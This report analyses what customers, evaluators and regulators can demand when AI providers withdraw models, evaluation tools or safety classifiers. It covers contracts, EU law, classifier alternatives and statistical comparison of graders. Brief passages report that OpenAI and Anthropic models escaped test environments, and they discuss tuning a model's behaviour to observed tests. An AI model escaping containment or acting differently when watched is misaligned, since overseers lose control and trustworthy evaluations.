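Standard terms often don't give customers enough time to challenge a withdrawal. Anthropic can end an agreement in 30 days, but a customer with a dispute has to attempt an informal settlement for 45 days before going to arbitration. OpenAI can retire a preview model in two weeks, and its informal period is 60 days. In both cases the customer could lose access before an arbitrator heard the case. Anthropic's terms let customers ask a court for an urgent order, but OpenAI's exception to arbitration for such orders covers unauthorised use and intellectual property, which is of little help to a customer trying to keep a tool.

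Longer notice would help, provided it covered tools as well as models. The notice period should start only when customers can export their work, including test cases, graders, settings and results, in a form they can run again. Evals customers were given six months' notice, but some spent part of that time looking for a way to export their work.

The old and new tools should also run side by side for a while, so that customers can tell whether a different result comes from the grader or the model. OpenAI doesn't promise this overlap for tools, although Evals customers could arrange it themselves if they installed Promptfoo before Evals became read-only on 31 October. When a model is replaced, the overlap should last long enough to repeat any important tests on the new one.

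The provider should have to give a specific reason in writing, particularly when it invokes a safety exception to shorten the notice. It could withhold details that would help an attacker and show them to an independent expert instead. Without a reason, a customer can't tell whether to ask for a repair, a delay or limited access.

OpenAI's agreement with the US government contains the most useful clause for disputes, which requires the company to keep providing the service until the dispute is over. Smaller customers are unlikely to get this for every feature, and a provider shouldn't have to keep running a dangerous feature during a dispute. But the provider could agree to preserve the customer's tests and a copy of the retired model or grader until an arbitrator decides.

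## What the law lets regulators, auditors and customers demand

Unlike contracts, laws can give rights to people who have no agreement with the provider. Several laws now cover AI models, online platforms and cloud services, but none clearly requires a provider to keep a safety tool running. The European Commission has the strongest rights under these laws, while customers mostly get help with leaving a provider.

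### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. Those companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It now has three main powers:

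1. It can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text.
2. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it may do this when documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.
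3. It can ask the provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists these measures.

A provider that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

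The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left other kinds of access open to dispute. In March 2026 the Commission drafted a regulation listing what it could request. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, Uuk (2026) welcomed the list partly because it might prevent long legal battles.

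The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps the list. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access can match that of the provider's own employees. That goes further than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which excludes the models' architecture. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

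Uuk also wanted an explicit right to versions of a model without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention these versions, but the provider's employees presumably have them, so the Commission could probably ask for them. He also proposed that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, but the final rules on evaluations don't require this, so the public might never learn the results.

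These powers could stop one kind of withdrawal, a provider's refusal to let the Commission examine a model on the European market. For example, if Anthropic sold Mythos 5.1 in the EU but kept it from European officials, the Commission could order access and set a deadline. It couldn't order access for AISI, which belongs to a government outside the EU, or make a provider reopen Evals. Article 93 mentions reducing a model's availability, but not increasing it.

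The Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market but allows other measures, so the Commission might be able to order a provider to preserve a model or its test records. It would need evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Closing a testing tool is not in itself an infringement, so the Commission probably couldn't use this power to keep one open.

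It is less clear whether regulators can inspect unreleased models, which are the ones evaluators most want to see. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

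The law can arguably be read more widely. Article 55, which sets the duties for the most capable models, covers risks from a model's development, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out. A company that already sells such a model might therefore have to account for how it tests the next one. Until a court decides, a provider that wants to withhold an unreleased model has a credible legal defence.

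### How the Commission has used its powers

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office. One set of questions concerned safety, including how companies use independent external evaluators. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

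On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

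Both companies had replied by 24 November. According to *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. That would mean the Commission has not yet ordered access to a model under Article 92. The expected investigations also concern accidents during tests, not withdrawn tools or access.

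### What evaluators can claim under the Code of Practice

Evaluators have no comparable power, but they benefit indirectly from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

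The exception for comparable models has the same weakness as letting a company decide how much access to give for a minor update, because the company's own tests may be the evidence that the model is comparable. The other exception, for providers that can't find an evaluator, could reward them for offering bad terms. If a provider offered three evaluators five days with a model and insisted on approving their reports, and all three declined, it could say it had tried to find someone. Because the exception requires "reasonable efforts", the AI Office can ask what the provider offered, but the evaluators who declined have no formal role in deciding whether those efforts were reasonable.

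Evaluators also need enough access to the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives examples, including access to a model's internal activations, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. But it requires only "appropriate" access, defined as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access because this definition doesn't specify what level a particular test needs.

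Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The recitals, which help courts interpret the law, mention them as an alternative to internal testing. Meta could therefore argue that it meets the duty another way. That argument would be harder for OpenAI to make because it signed the Code.

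If OpenAI ended its agreement with Apollo, Apollo couldn't use the Code to regain access. The Code would still require OpenAI to find a qualified evaluator for its next model, unless an exception applied. The search might delay the release, and the AI Office would have a reason to ask what had gone wrong. The AI Office's options are also limited, because the part of Article 93 that lets it request compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, not Article 55. The office could seek a fine, or run its own evaluation and ask for changes if the results were worrying.

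The AI Office is also deciding who counts as independent. The Code excludes evaluators that depend on the provider for money, operations or management. In July 2026 the office discussed a scoring system with experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published its current views in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. When the Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have such contracts, so the organisations that know these companies best may be harder to appoint. Uuk had suggested ignoring past ties until August 2028 because so few people are qualified.

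The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies. The questions include when a provider may redact or delay a report and how to settle disputes over an assessment's scope. Evaluators have been negotiating both issues with OpenAI and Anthropic one contract at a time. The workshop won't create rights, but the AI Office could later use the answers to judge whether a company's arrangements are good enough.

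Under the Code, signatories also should not retaliate against employees who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. This protection doesn't clearly extend to talking to an evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

### A stronger model in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives outside researchers a legal claim to companies' data. Under Article 40, they can apply for data to study systemic risks on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If it approves the application, it sends the company a request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the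 data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to accept them.

This route opened in October 2025. A simpler part of the article covers publicly visible platform data, and the Commission has enforced it against X. In February 2023 X, then called Twitter, ended free access to its API, which made much academic research on the platform unaffordable. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

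The fine shows that regulators can enforce a legal right to access, but slowly. It came two years after the Commission opened its case and nearly three years after the API change. That delay is too long for a study of an election, or of a model that a company will soon replace.

Article 40 could stop a platform from cutting off researchers who meet the article's conditions. It doesn't cover a language model's weights or a classifier like Perspective, because those aren't platform data. A similar article for AI models would let evaluators apply for access through someone other than the provider, a right that neither the AI Act nor the Code gives them. The provider could still raise security objections, but someone else would judge them.

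### Audits under American state laws

American states have mostly asked AI developers to disclose more or to let someone check their work. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither duty gives outside auditors a right of access to the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess a new frontier model. A developer that shut its evaluators out could still comply by disclosing that it had done so.

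Illinois SB 315 would have more effect, since it provides for annual audits from 2028. A developer that needs an audit every year can't easily do without auditors, and an auditor that sees too little can refuse to give a favourable opinion. This gives auditors leverage, but not a right of access. If a developer withholds its test records, an auditor with only a contract can resign or qualify its report, while one with a statutory right could ask a court for the records. The developer could also replace a demanding auditor with a more accommodating one, unless the law restricts this.

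Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the people who audit and certify AI. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. This could have made audits more trustworthy, but it would not have given auditors more access. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have made access a condition of that protection, but a developer willing to give up the protection could still have refused access.

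The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could dismiss its auditor the next day. Falsely claiming that the auditor was still at work would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.

### What business customers can demand

The EU's Data Act comes closest to making a provider keep a tool running, though only for a while. It has applied since September 2025 and is meant to stop cloud companies from making it hard for customers to leave. A customer can move to another provider or to its own computers, and the contract may require at most two months' notice. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider has to help with the move and "continue the provision of the functions or services under the contract". Customers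 can extend the transition once, for as long as they consider appropriate. They then get at least 30 more days to retrieve their data.

It is uncertain whether this helps when the provider ends the service. The rules describe a customer who decides to leave, and a provider could argue that a function it has lawfully discontinued is no longer "under the contract". A customer could answer that the right to switch would mean little if a provider could defeat it by closing the service halfway through the move. The customer seems to have the better argument if it asked to switch before the shutdown, but a weak one if it asked afterwards.

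The Data Act also covers only "data processing services", which give customers network access to shared, scalable computing resources. A hosted platform like Evals plausibly qualifies. But the rules are written for customers whose contract ends when the switch is complete, and many Evals users wanted to move their tests and keep using OpenAI's models.

The right to export data is more useful. It covers what the customer put into the service, what came out and related metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets. An Evals customer could reasonably claim its test cases, its own grading instructions and its results, but it couldn't claim the code of OpenAI's built-in graders. The file that cboisen found, which had results but no prompts or graders, would probably not have been enough. But OpenAI would not have had to supply a file that ran in Promptfoo, because the Act requires only a common,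 machine-readable format for this kind of service.

Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model, which the AI Act calls downstream providers, can also complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which cover technical documentation, copyright, serious incidents and the evaluation of systemic risks. Closing a customer's testing tool is not a listed ground for complaint, but a customer could complain that a provider no longer evaluates its own model properly, perhaps because it has stopped working with outside evaluators.

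Evaluators can't use this channel unless they also sell an AI system built on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. People professionally connected to a provider can also report through an anonymous channel. An evaluator working inside the company might qualify, though the Commission more clearly intended it for employees.

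Customers have a good reason not to complain, because they must give their names. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the company they complain about can see the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Uuk warned that a provider could retaliate by worsening access, raising prices or ending the service. He proposed that the Commission keep complainants' identities confidential by default.

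A complaint doesn't suspend a shutdown, and the Commission gives no deadline for deciding one. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing them without a fine. At best, the complaint could lead the AI Office to ask questions that the provider must answer. The answers could expose a problem, but probably not in time to delay a shutdown.

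### What consumers can demand

The Digital Content Directive gives European consumers a different remedy. If a company changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, the contract must allow such changes and give a valid reason for them. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can end the contract within 30 days and get a proportional refund of anything prepaid, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

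Suppose a consumer buys a yearly subscription to a chatbot because it shows its reasoning, and the provider removes that feature halfway through the year. The consumer could argue that the loss is more than minor and ask for about half the money back. If the contract gave no valid reason for such changes, the consumer could also argue that the provider had no right to remove the feature, and ask for it to be restored. Few people would go to court over this, but a consumer organisation might.

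The directive wouldn't help a consumer whose chatbot became less safe because its developer had lost a testing tool. The consumer bought the chatbot and has no contract for the tests. The directive doesn't cover businesses either.

### A worked example

Imagine a Dutch company that sells software for ranking job applicants, built on an OpenAI model. The company uses OpenAI's Evals tool to check whether changing an applicant's name changes the ranking. The AI Act generally treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the company will need to document tests like these. On 3 June 2026, it learns that Evals will shut down on 30 November.

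The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems like this one to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That gives the company a year and two days after the shutdown to rebuild the tests. Losing the tool won't excuse the company if it misses that deadline.

The most useful thing the company can demand is its data. If it asks OpenAI on 1 July to help it switch, and the contract requires the full two months' notice, the transition begins on 1 September and ends by 1 October. The company can then retrieve data until at least 31 October, the day Evals becomes read-only. These steps all happen while the platform still exists, so the question of whether the Data Act applies to closures may never arise.

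If the company waits until 15 October to give notice, the same periods run past the shutdown. The notice period would end on 15 December, the transition on 14 January 2027 and the minimum retrieval period on 13 February. The company could argue that OpenAI must keep its tests until February. OpenAI could reply that the Act doesn't govern a service that has closed for everyone. The company might win, but it would be unwise to leave the only copy of its tests on OpenAI's servers during the dispute.

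If OpenAI refuses to give the company the data, the company can complain to the Dutch authority responsible for the Data Act. The AI Office has no role in this part of the dispute.

Article 53 of the AI Act also entitles the company to documentation from OpenAI that explains the model's abilities and limits well enough for the company to meet its own duties. If the company asks for more information, OpenAI should normally answer within 14 days under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice. This information won't replace the lost tests, because OpenAI doesn't know how the company's software ranks Dutch job applications. If OpenAI doesn't answer, the company has proper grounds to complain to the AI Office.

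| Demand | Addressed to | Timing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases, grading instructions and results | OpenAI | Best made by 1 July, and before 31 October at the latest | Good, if the Data Act covers Evals |
| Continued service during the move | OpenAI | Before the shutdown | Uncertain |
| Documentation about the model | OpenAI | Normally 14 days for further information | Good |
| Enforcement of the export right | Dutch Data Act authority | No fixed date for a result | Depends on the authority |
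| Enforcement of the documentation duty | AI Office | No deadline for a decision | Unlikely to help before the shutdown |
| Evals itself, after 30 November | OpenAI | None | Very weak |

The company may be in a better position with its next tool. Article 25(4), one of the postponed rules, requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools or services used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The recitals include testing and evaluation among the purposes of such tools. The article sets no minimum period for keeping a tool available, but it gives the company a legal reason to ask for notice and a usable export before it signs.

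That won't help if the company moves to Promptfoo, because the article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools. The company would still have its own copy of the software.

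## Switching to another tool or provider

A customer who loses a testing tool can usually replace it long before an arbitrator or regulator decides a complaint. Depending on what they have lost, customers may need only a new tool, or they may need a different model provider, or software and model weights that they run on their own computers.

### What each kind of switch repairs

A new tool lets users run tests again, as Promptfoo does for Evals customers, but it doesn't bring back the old grader or any results they didn't save.

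Switching to another model provider can help if the withdrawn feature was part of the model's API. A developer who needs fine-tuning, for example, can look for a company that still sells it. But the product will then run on a different model, and the developer will have to repeat the tests because the old results are weak evidence of how the new model behaves. The new provider may also withdraw the same feature later.

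Users and auditors can recover the most lost access by running a model's weights themselves. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run locally under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can keep the same version for years, see the probabilities behind its answers and train it further, but they have to provide the hardware and do the maintenance.

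An auditor can switch tools but not models, because the audit is about a particular model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Even Meta's Muse Glimmer is a smaller model distilled from Muse. Studying Muse Glimmer might give an auditor some ideas about what to look for in Muse, but it wouldn't show that Muse is safe.

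### Substitutes for a hosted safety classifier

Users of Perspective need a new classifier by the end of December. Four common candidates differ in how stable they are and who controls them.

| Classifier | Versions | Languages | Who defines harm | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Weights last updated in 2021 | 7 | Jigsaw, through its labels | Not a downloaded copy |
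| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | The model can change without a change of name | Many; OpenAI reports gains in 40 | OpenAI, in 13 categories | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed weights | 8 | MLCommons, plus one category from Meta | Only from users who breach the licence or sue over intellectual property |
| ShieldGemma | Fixed weights in three sizes | English | Google, though users can change the wording | Google may restrict use that it believes breaches its terms |

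Detoxify comes closest to measuring what Perspective measures, because its makers trained it on labelled comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Hanu and Thewlis report in *Detoxify* that its multilingual model has an AUC of 92.11%, which means it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one about 92% of the time. The AUC ranges from 89% for Italian to 97% for Turkish, which Perspective doesn't support. They warn that Detoxify is likely to flag any comment with a swear word, even a self-deprecating joke.

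Detoxify's October 2026 update made the software work with current versions of other programs and added a configuration for training a newer type of model, but the newest weights listed are still from 2021. Unchanged weights help researchers compare results over time, though the model may miss recent slang. Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, warns in *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that the models on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library, so researchers should also record where they got their copy. The library download is less than 30 kilobytes and doesn't include the weights, so anyone making an archive has to save those separately. Unitary also offers Detoxify as a hosted service in *Detoxify endpoints*, but people who use it depend on the company again.

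OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and easy to use. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the current model as more accurate than the previous one, especially in languages other than English. But OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously and warns that customers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate their rules. A website that blocks every comment scoring above 0.8 could therefore start blocking different comments even though its rule hasn't changed.

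OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists a dated version of the model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the company for offering the model only as omni-moderation-latest. The examples in OpenAI's November guide use only the undated name, so customers should check that the dated version still works before they rely on it. OpenAI's mid-November list of planned shutdowns did not include the moderation model, but the company has already retired the model's predecessors.

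Customers can now get moderation scores in the same response as an OpenAI model's answer. This saves a request, but one company then supplies both the model and the check on it. A business that wants an independent check needs a second classifier.

Llama Guard 4 is a language model that reads a prompt or an answer, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories of harm it found. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* reports average results from the company's own tests. In English, the model caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43%, two percentage points less than the previous version, and wrongly flagged 3%.

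An 11% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong when few answers are harmful. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 English answers are harmful. At Meta's rates, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 35 of them but would also flag about 105 of the 950 harmless answers, so three in four flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flags, but counting them would be a poor way to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

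The model runs on a single graphics processor, and the licence lets users pass on copies, so people who have it can keep using and sharing it if Meta stops offering the download. Other companies can host it, as NVIDIA does (*meta / llama-guard-4-12b*). However, if a user breaches the licence, Meta can end it and require the user to delete the model.

ShieldGemma users put their rule into the prompt, for example a ban on hate speech, and the model answers yes or no. A newspaper can therefore use a different rule from a children's website, but the published results apply only to Google's wording. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.73 on ToxicChat, a set of conversations with a chatbot, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's moderation API. On OpenAI's own test set, the scores were much closer, at 0.81 to 0.82 for ShieldGemma and 0.79 for OpenAI's API. The comparison dates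 from 2024 and probably used an OpenAI model that has since been retired. It also used the best threshold for each model, which a customer wouldn't know in advance. The newer ShieldGemma 2 classifies images, according to its own model card, so it can't replace the text version.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* allow it to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that it reasonably believes breaches the agreement. Google probably could not do this to a copy on an offline computer, but a business might not want to keep using the model after Google had told it to stop.

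The published figures don't show which classifier is best, because some are AUC scores, others are F1 scores or error rates, and the test sets differ. Meta left out comparisons with other companies because competitors' classifiers follow different policies. Choosing a classifier therefore requires testing the candidates on a hand-labelled sample of one's own texts.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier combines traceable versions with a clear account of what it measures. This is a little harsh about the traceability of downloadable classifiers, since a researcher can publish the exact file and prompt with the results so that others can repeat the measurement. It is harder to establish what the score means, and switching from Perspective to Detoxify leaves most of that problem unsolved.

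The choice of classifier therefore depends on the work. A newspaper with comments in a dozen languages may reasonably use OpenAI's endpoint and review its thresholds now and then. A researcher who wants others to be able to check the results should use a model they can download. Later switches can be easier with software such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which gives several classifiers, including OpenAI's, a common interface, as *OpenAI Moderation* describes. However, the library supports only version 3 of Llama Guard, not version 4, according to *Llama Guard*, from the same documentation.

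### How lm-evaluation-harness records changes to a test

A downloaded test can also change if its maintainers correct a question or alter the scoring. The research group EleutherAI tracks such changes in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models. The program organises tests into tasks, each with its own questions, instructions and scoring rule. Hartmann and colleagues explain that every task has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change could make new results incompatible with old ones. Contributors also record the date, a description and the pull request, the proposed code change that others could review.

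Suppose version 1 of an arithmetic task accepts "12" but rejects "12." with a full stop. A contributor fixes the scoring and raises the version to 2. A model that scored 70% on version 1 might score 75% on version 2 even though its arithmetic hasn't improved. A reader who sees the two version numbers knows not to compare the scores, and can run version 1 again from the old code. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model, users had no version numbers to alert them to the change and could not run the old model again.

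The system depends on contributors noticing that a change matters. It also does not record changes outside the task, such as a provider replacing the model behind an API. If a task uses a hosted model as its judge, researchers have to record that model's version separately.

### Comparing an old grader with a new one

When a grader has to be replaced, the best way to measure the effect is to have the old and new graders score the same stored answers. The following numbers are invented.

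A company has saved 500 answers from its chatbot. The old grader passes 400 of them, or 80%. The new grader fails 30 of those 400 and passes 10 that the old one failed, so it passes 380, or 76%.

| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old grader passes | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Old grader fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

The chatbot can't have caused the fall, because its answers are the same. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method for paired results, can help the company tell whether the new grader is stricter or the two graders just disagree at random about difficult answers.

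The test ignores the 460 answers on which the graders agree, since they don't show which grader is stricter. That leaves 40 disagreements. If neither grader were stricter, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and one would expect about 20 on each side. The actual split is 30 to 10. The test squares the difference between these numbers and divides by their sum:

*(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10*

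If chance alone were at work, the result would average about 1 and would reach 10 in only about 2 of every 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.002). The company can therefore be fairly confident that the new grader is stricter on answers like these. The estimated difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.5.

The 80% and 76% figures come from the same set of answers, so the usual test for separate samples is unsuitable. It gives a p-value of about 0.13, and the company might wrongly dismiss the difference as chance.

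People need to read the 40 disputed answers to find out which grader is right, because McNemar's test can't show that. If most of the 30 new failures contain dangerous advice, the old grader was too lenient and the company is better off without it.

The company also needs to save the old grader's verdict on each answer before the shutdown. If it saved only the totals, 400 and 380, it would know that one group of disagreements was larger by 20, but not how many there were. The split could be 20 to 0, which would be very strong evidence that the new grader is stricter, or 120 to 100, which would be weak evidence.

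Customers who followed OpenAI's migration guide could easily have missed this comparison. They would have started a fresh run in Promptfoo, which generates new answers, so they couldn't tell whether a lower pass rate came from the grader or the answers.

When a later version of the chatbot scores 71% with the new grader, the company should compare that with the new grader's earlier 76%, not the old grader's 80%. It shouldn't add 4 points to every new score to match the old scale, because the graders may disagree by more, or in the other direction, on different answers.

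### What to do before a shutdown

A customer who hears about a closure can do much of this work in the first few weeks.

1. Export the test cases, the graders and the result for every answer. For a grader that uses a model as judge, this includes the instructions, the threshold and the name of the judge model. Then try to run the exported test somewhere else, to check that nothing is missing.
2. Record the versions of the tested model, the judge and the software, with the date of each run. Hartmann and colleagues advise the same for Perspective scores, along with the threshold.
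3. Run both tools on the same stored answers while the old one still works. If the old grader uses a model as judge, run it twice, to find out how often it disagrees with itself.
4. Keep a set of answers that people have labelled, including some that both graders passed. These labels will still be useful when the next grader disappears.

Users with large collections need to start saving them early, since Hartmann and colleagues took three months to save their archive of Perspective scores. European customers whose provider won't supply an export may be able to demand one under the EU's Data Act.

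Companies can find out about model shutdowns more easily than tool shutdowns. Software can check for a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's API, so a company can set up an automatic warning. OpenAI describes no equivalent for features like Evals, so someone has to read its emails and check its list of shutdowns.

### What switching costs

None of the companies or users in these cases seems to have published how many hours a switch took. The clearest measured drawback is that results become harder to compare. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old prompts with a newer version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by almost half. Switching to a different classifier could easily change results as much.

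The new tool may also process more of each comment. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention the limit. A classifier that processes the entire comment might flag an insult near the end that Perspective never processed. A newspaper could mistake the extra flags for a sudden increase in abuse.

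Checking the new grader takes staff time. If two people each spend a minute on 500 answers, they will work almost 17 hours before they discuss their disagreements, and specialists in medicine or law may need much longer. Engineers may also have to rebuild connections to other software. The whole move might take an afternoon for a small company with a few exact-match tests, but much longer for a bank with hundreds of tests and several kinds of grader.

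Switching graders can complicate compliance records. Suppose the company in the example has a written rule that it releases a chatbot only if at least 78% of its answers pass. The same chatbot met this rule under the old grader but fails it under the new one. The company could lower the threshold to 74%, but an auditor who sees a safety threshold fall in the week of a release will want an explanation. The comparison on the 500 answers explains the change, so the company should keep it with the old reports, which remain accurate records of what the old grader found.

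A company that runs a classifier itself has to supply the hardware. Detoxify runs on an ordinary processor by default, but the largest ShieldGemma model has 27 billion parameters and needs far more powerful hardware. The company also has to decide when to replace a model that no longer classifies current slang correctly. It can keep the old model for comparisons and use a newer one for moderation.

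### Whether competition disciplines providers

Providers could argue that customers don't need special protection, because a company that keeps closing useful tools will lose business to one that doesn't. That only works if customers can judge quality, find a good alternative and afford the move.

A safety tool's quality is hard to judge, because a grader that misses dangerous answers produces a reassuring report. Published results don't help much when each developer tests its classifier differently. A customer with a good set of labelled answers can use it to compare tools, but many customers won't have one.

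Customers of Evals could choose between several products that do nearly the same job, but people who want to detect hate speech have poor alternatives. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective did very badly on real-world data and still outperformed academic models.

How hard it is to switch also depends on whether others switch. Researchers who used Perspective would have found it easier to leave together than alone, but nobody was in charge of arranging that.

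Giving a tool away can also weaken competition. Perspective was free, so Jigsaw lost no revenue when a user left. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the lack of a price also left the field without an alternative, and it is certainly hard to sell a toxicity classifier when Google gives one away. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free. A business that dislikes a change to it could move its spending on OpenAI's other products to another provider, but that would be an expensive way to object to a change in one classifier.

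Competition sometimes leads companies to release models that users can keep. According to Fortune, Meta first released open-weight models partly to set itself apart from companies that sold only controlled access. People who downloaded those models can keep using them whatever Meta does later, as long as they follow the licence. But Meta doesn't have to release the weights of its next model.

Competition probably works best for customers who pay a lot, keep their tests portable and can credibly threaten to switch. It does little for evaluators, who usually aren't paying customers and can't study another company's model instead.

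## Objecting to a withdrawal

Customers who don't want to switch can object to a withdrawal, and evaluators often have no other option. If they have no enforceable right, they have to put pressure on the provider by threatening its sales, its reputation or the credibility of its safety claims. The best-documented success came in August 2025, when ChatGPT users persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model it had just removed. Six months later OpenAI removed the model again, and protests failed to bring it back.

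### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a consumer model rather than a safety tool, was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, says it restored the model "within days". Both could be right if OpenAI announced the reversal before it restored access.

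OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

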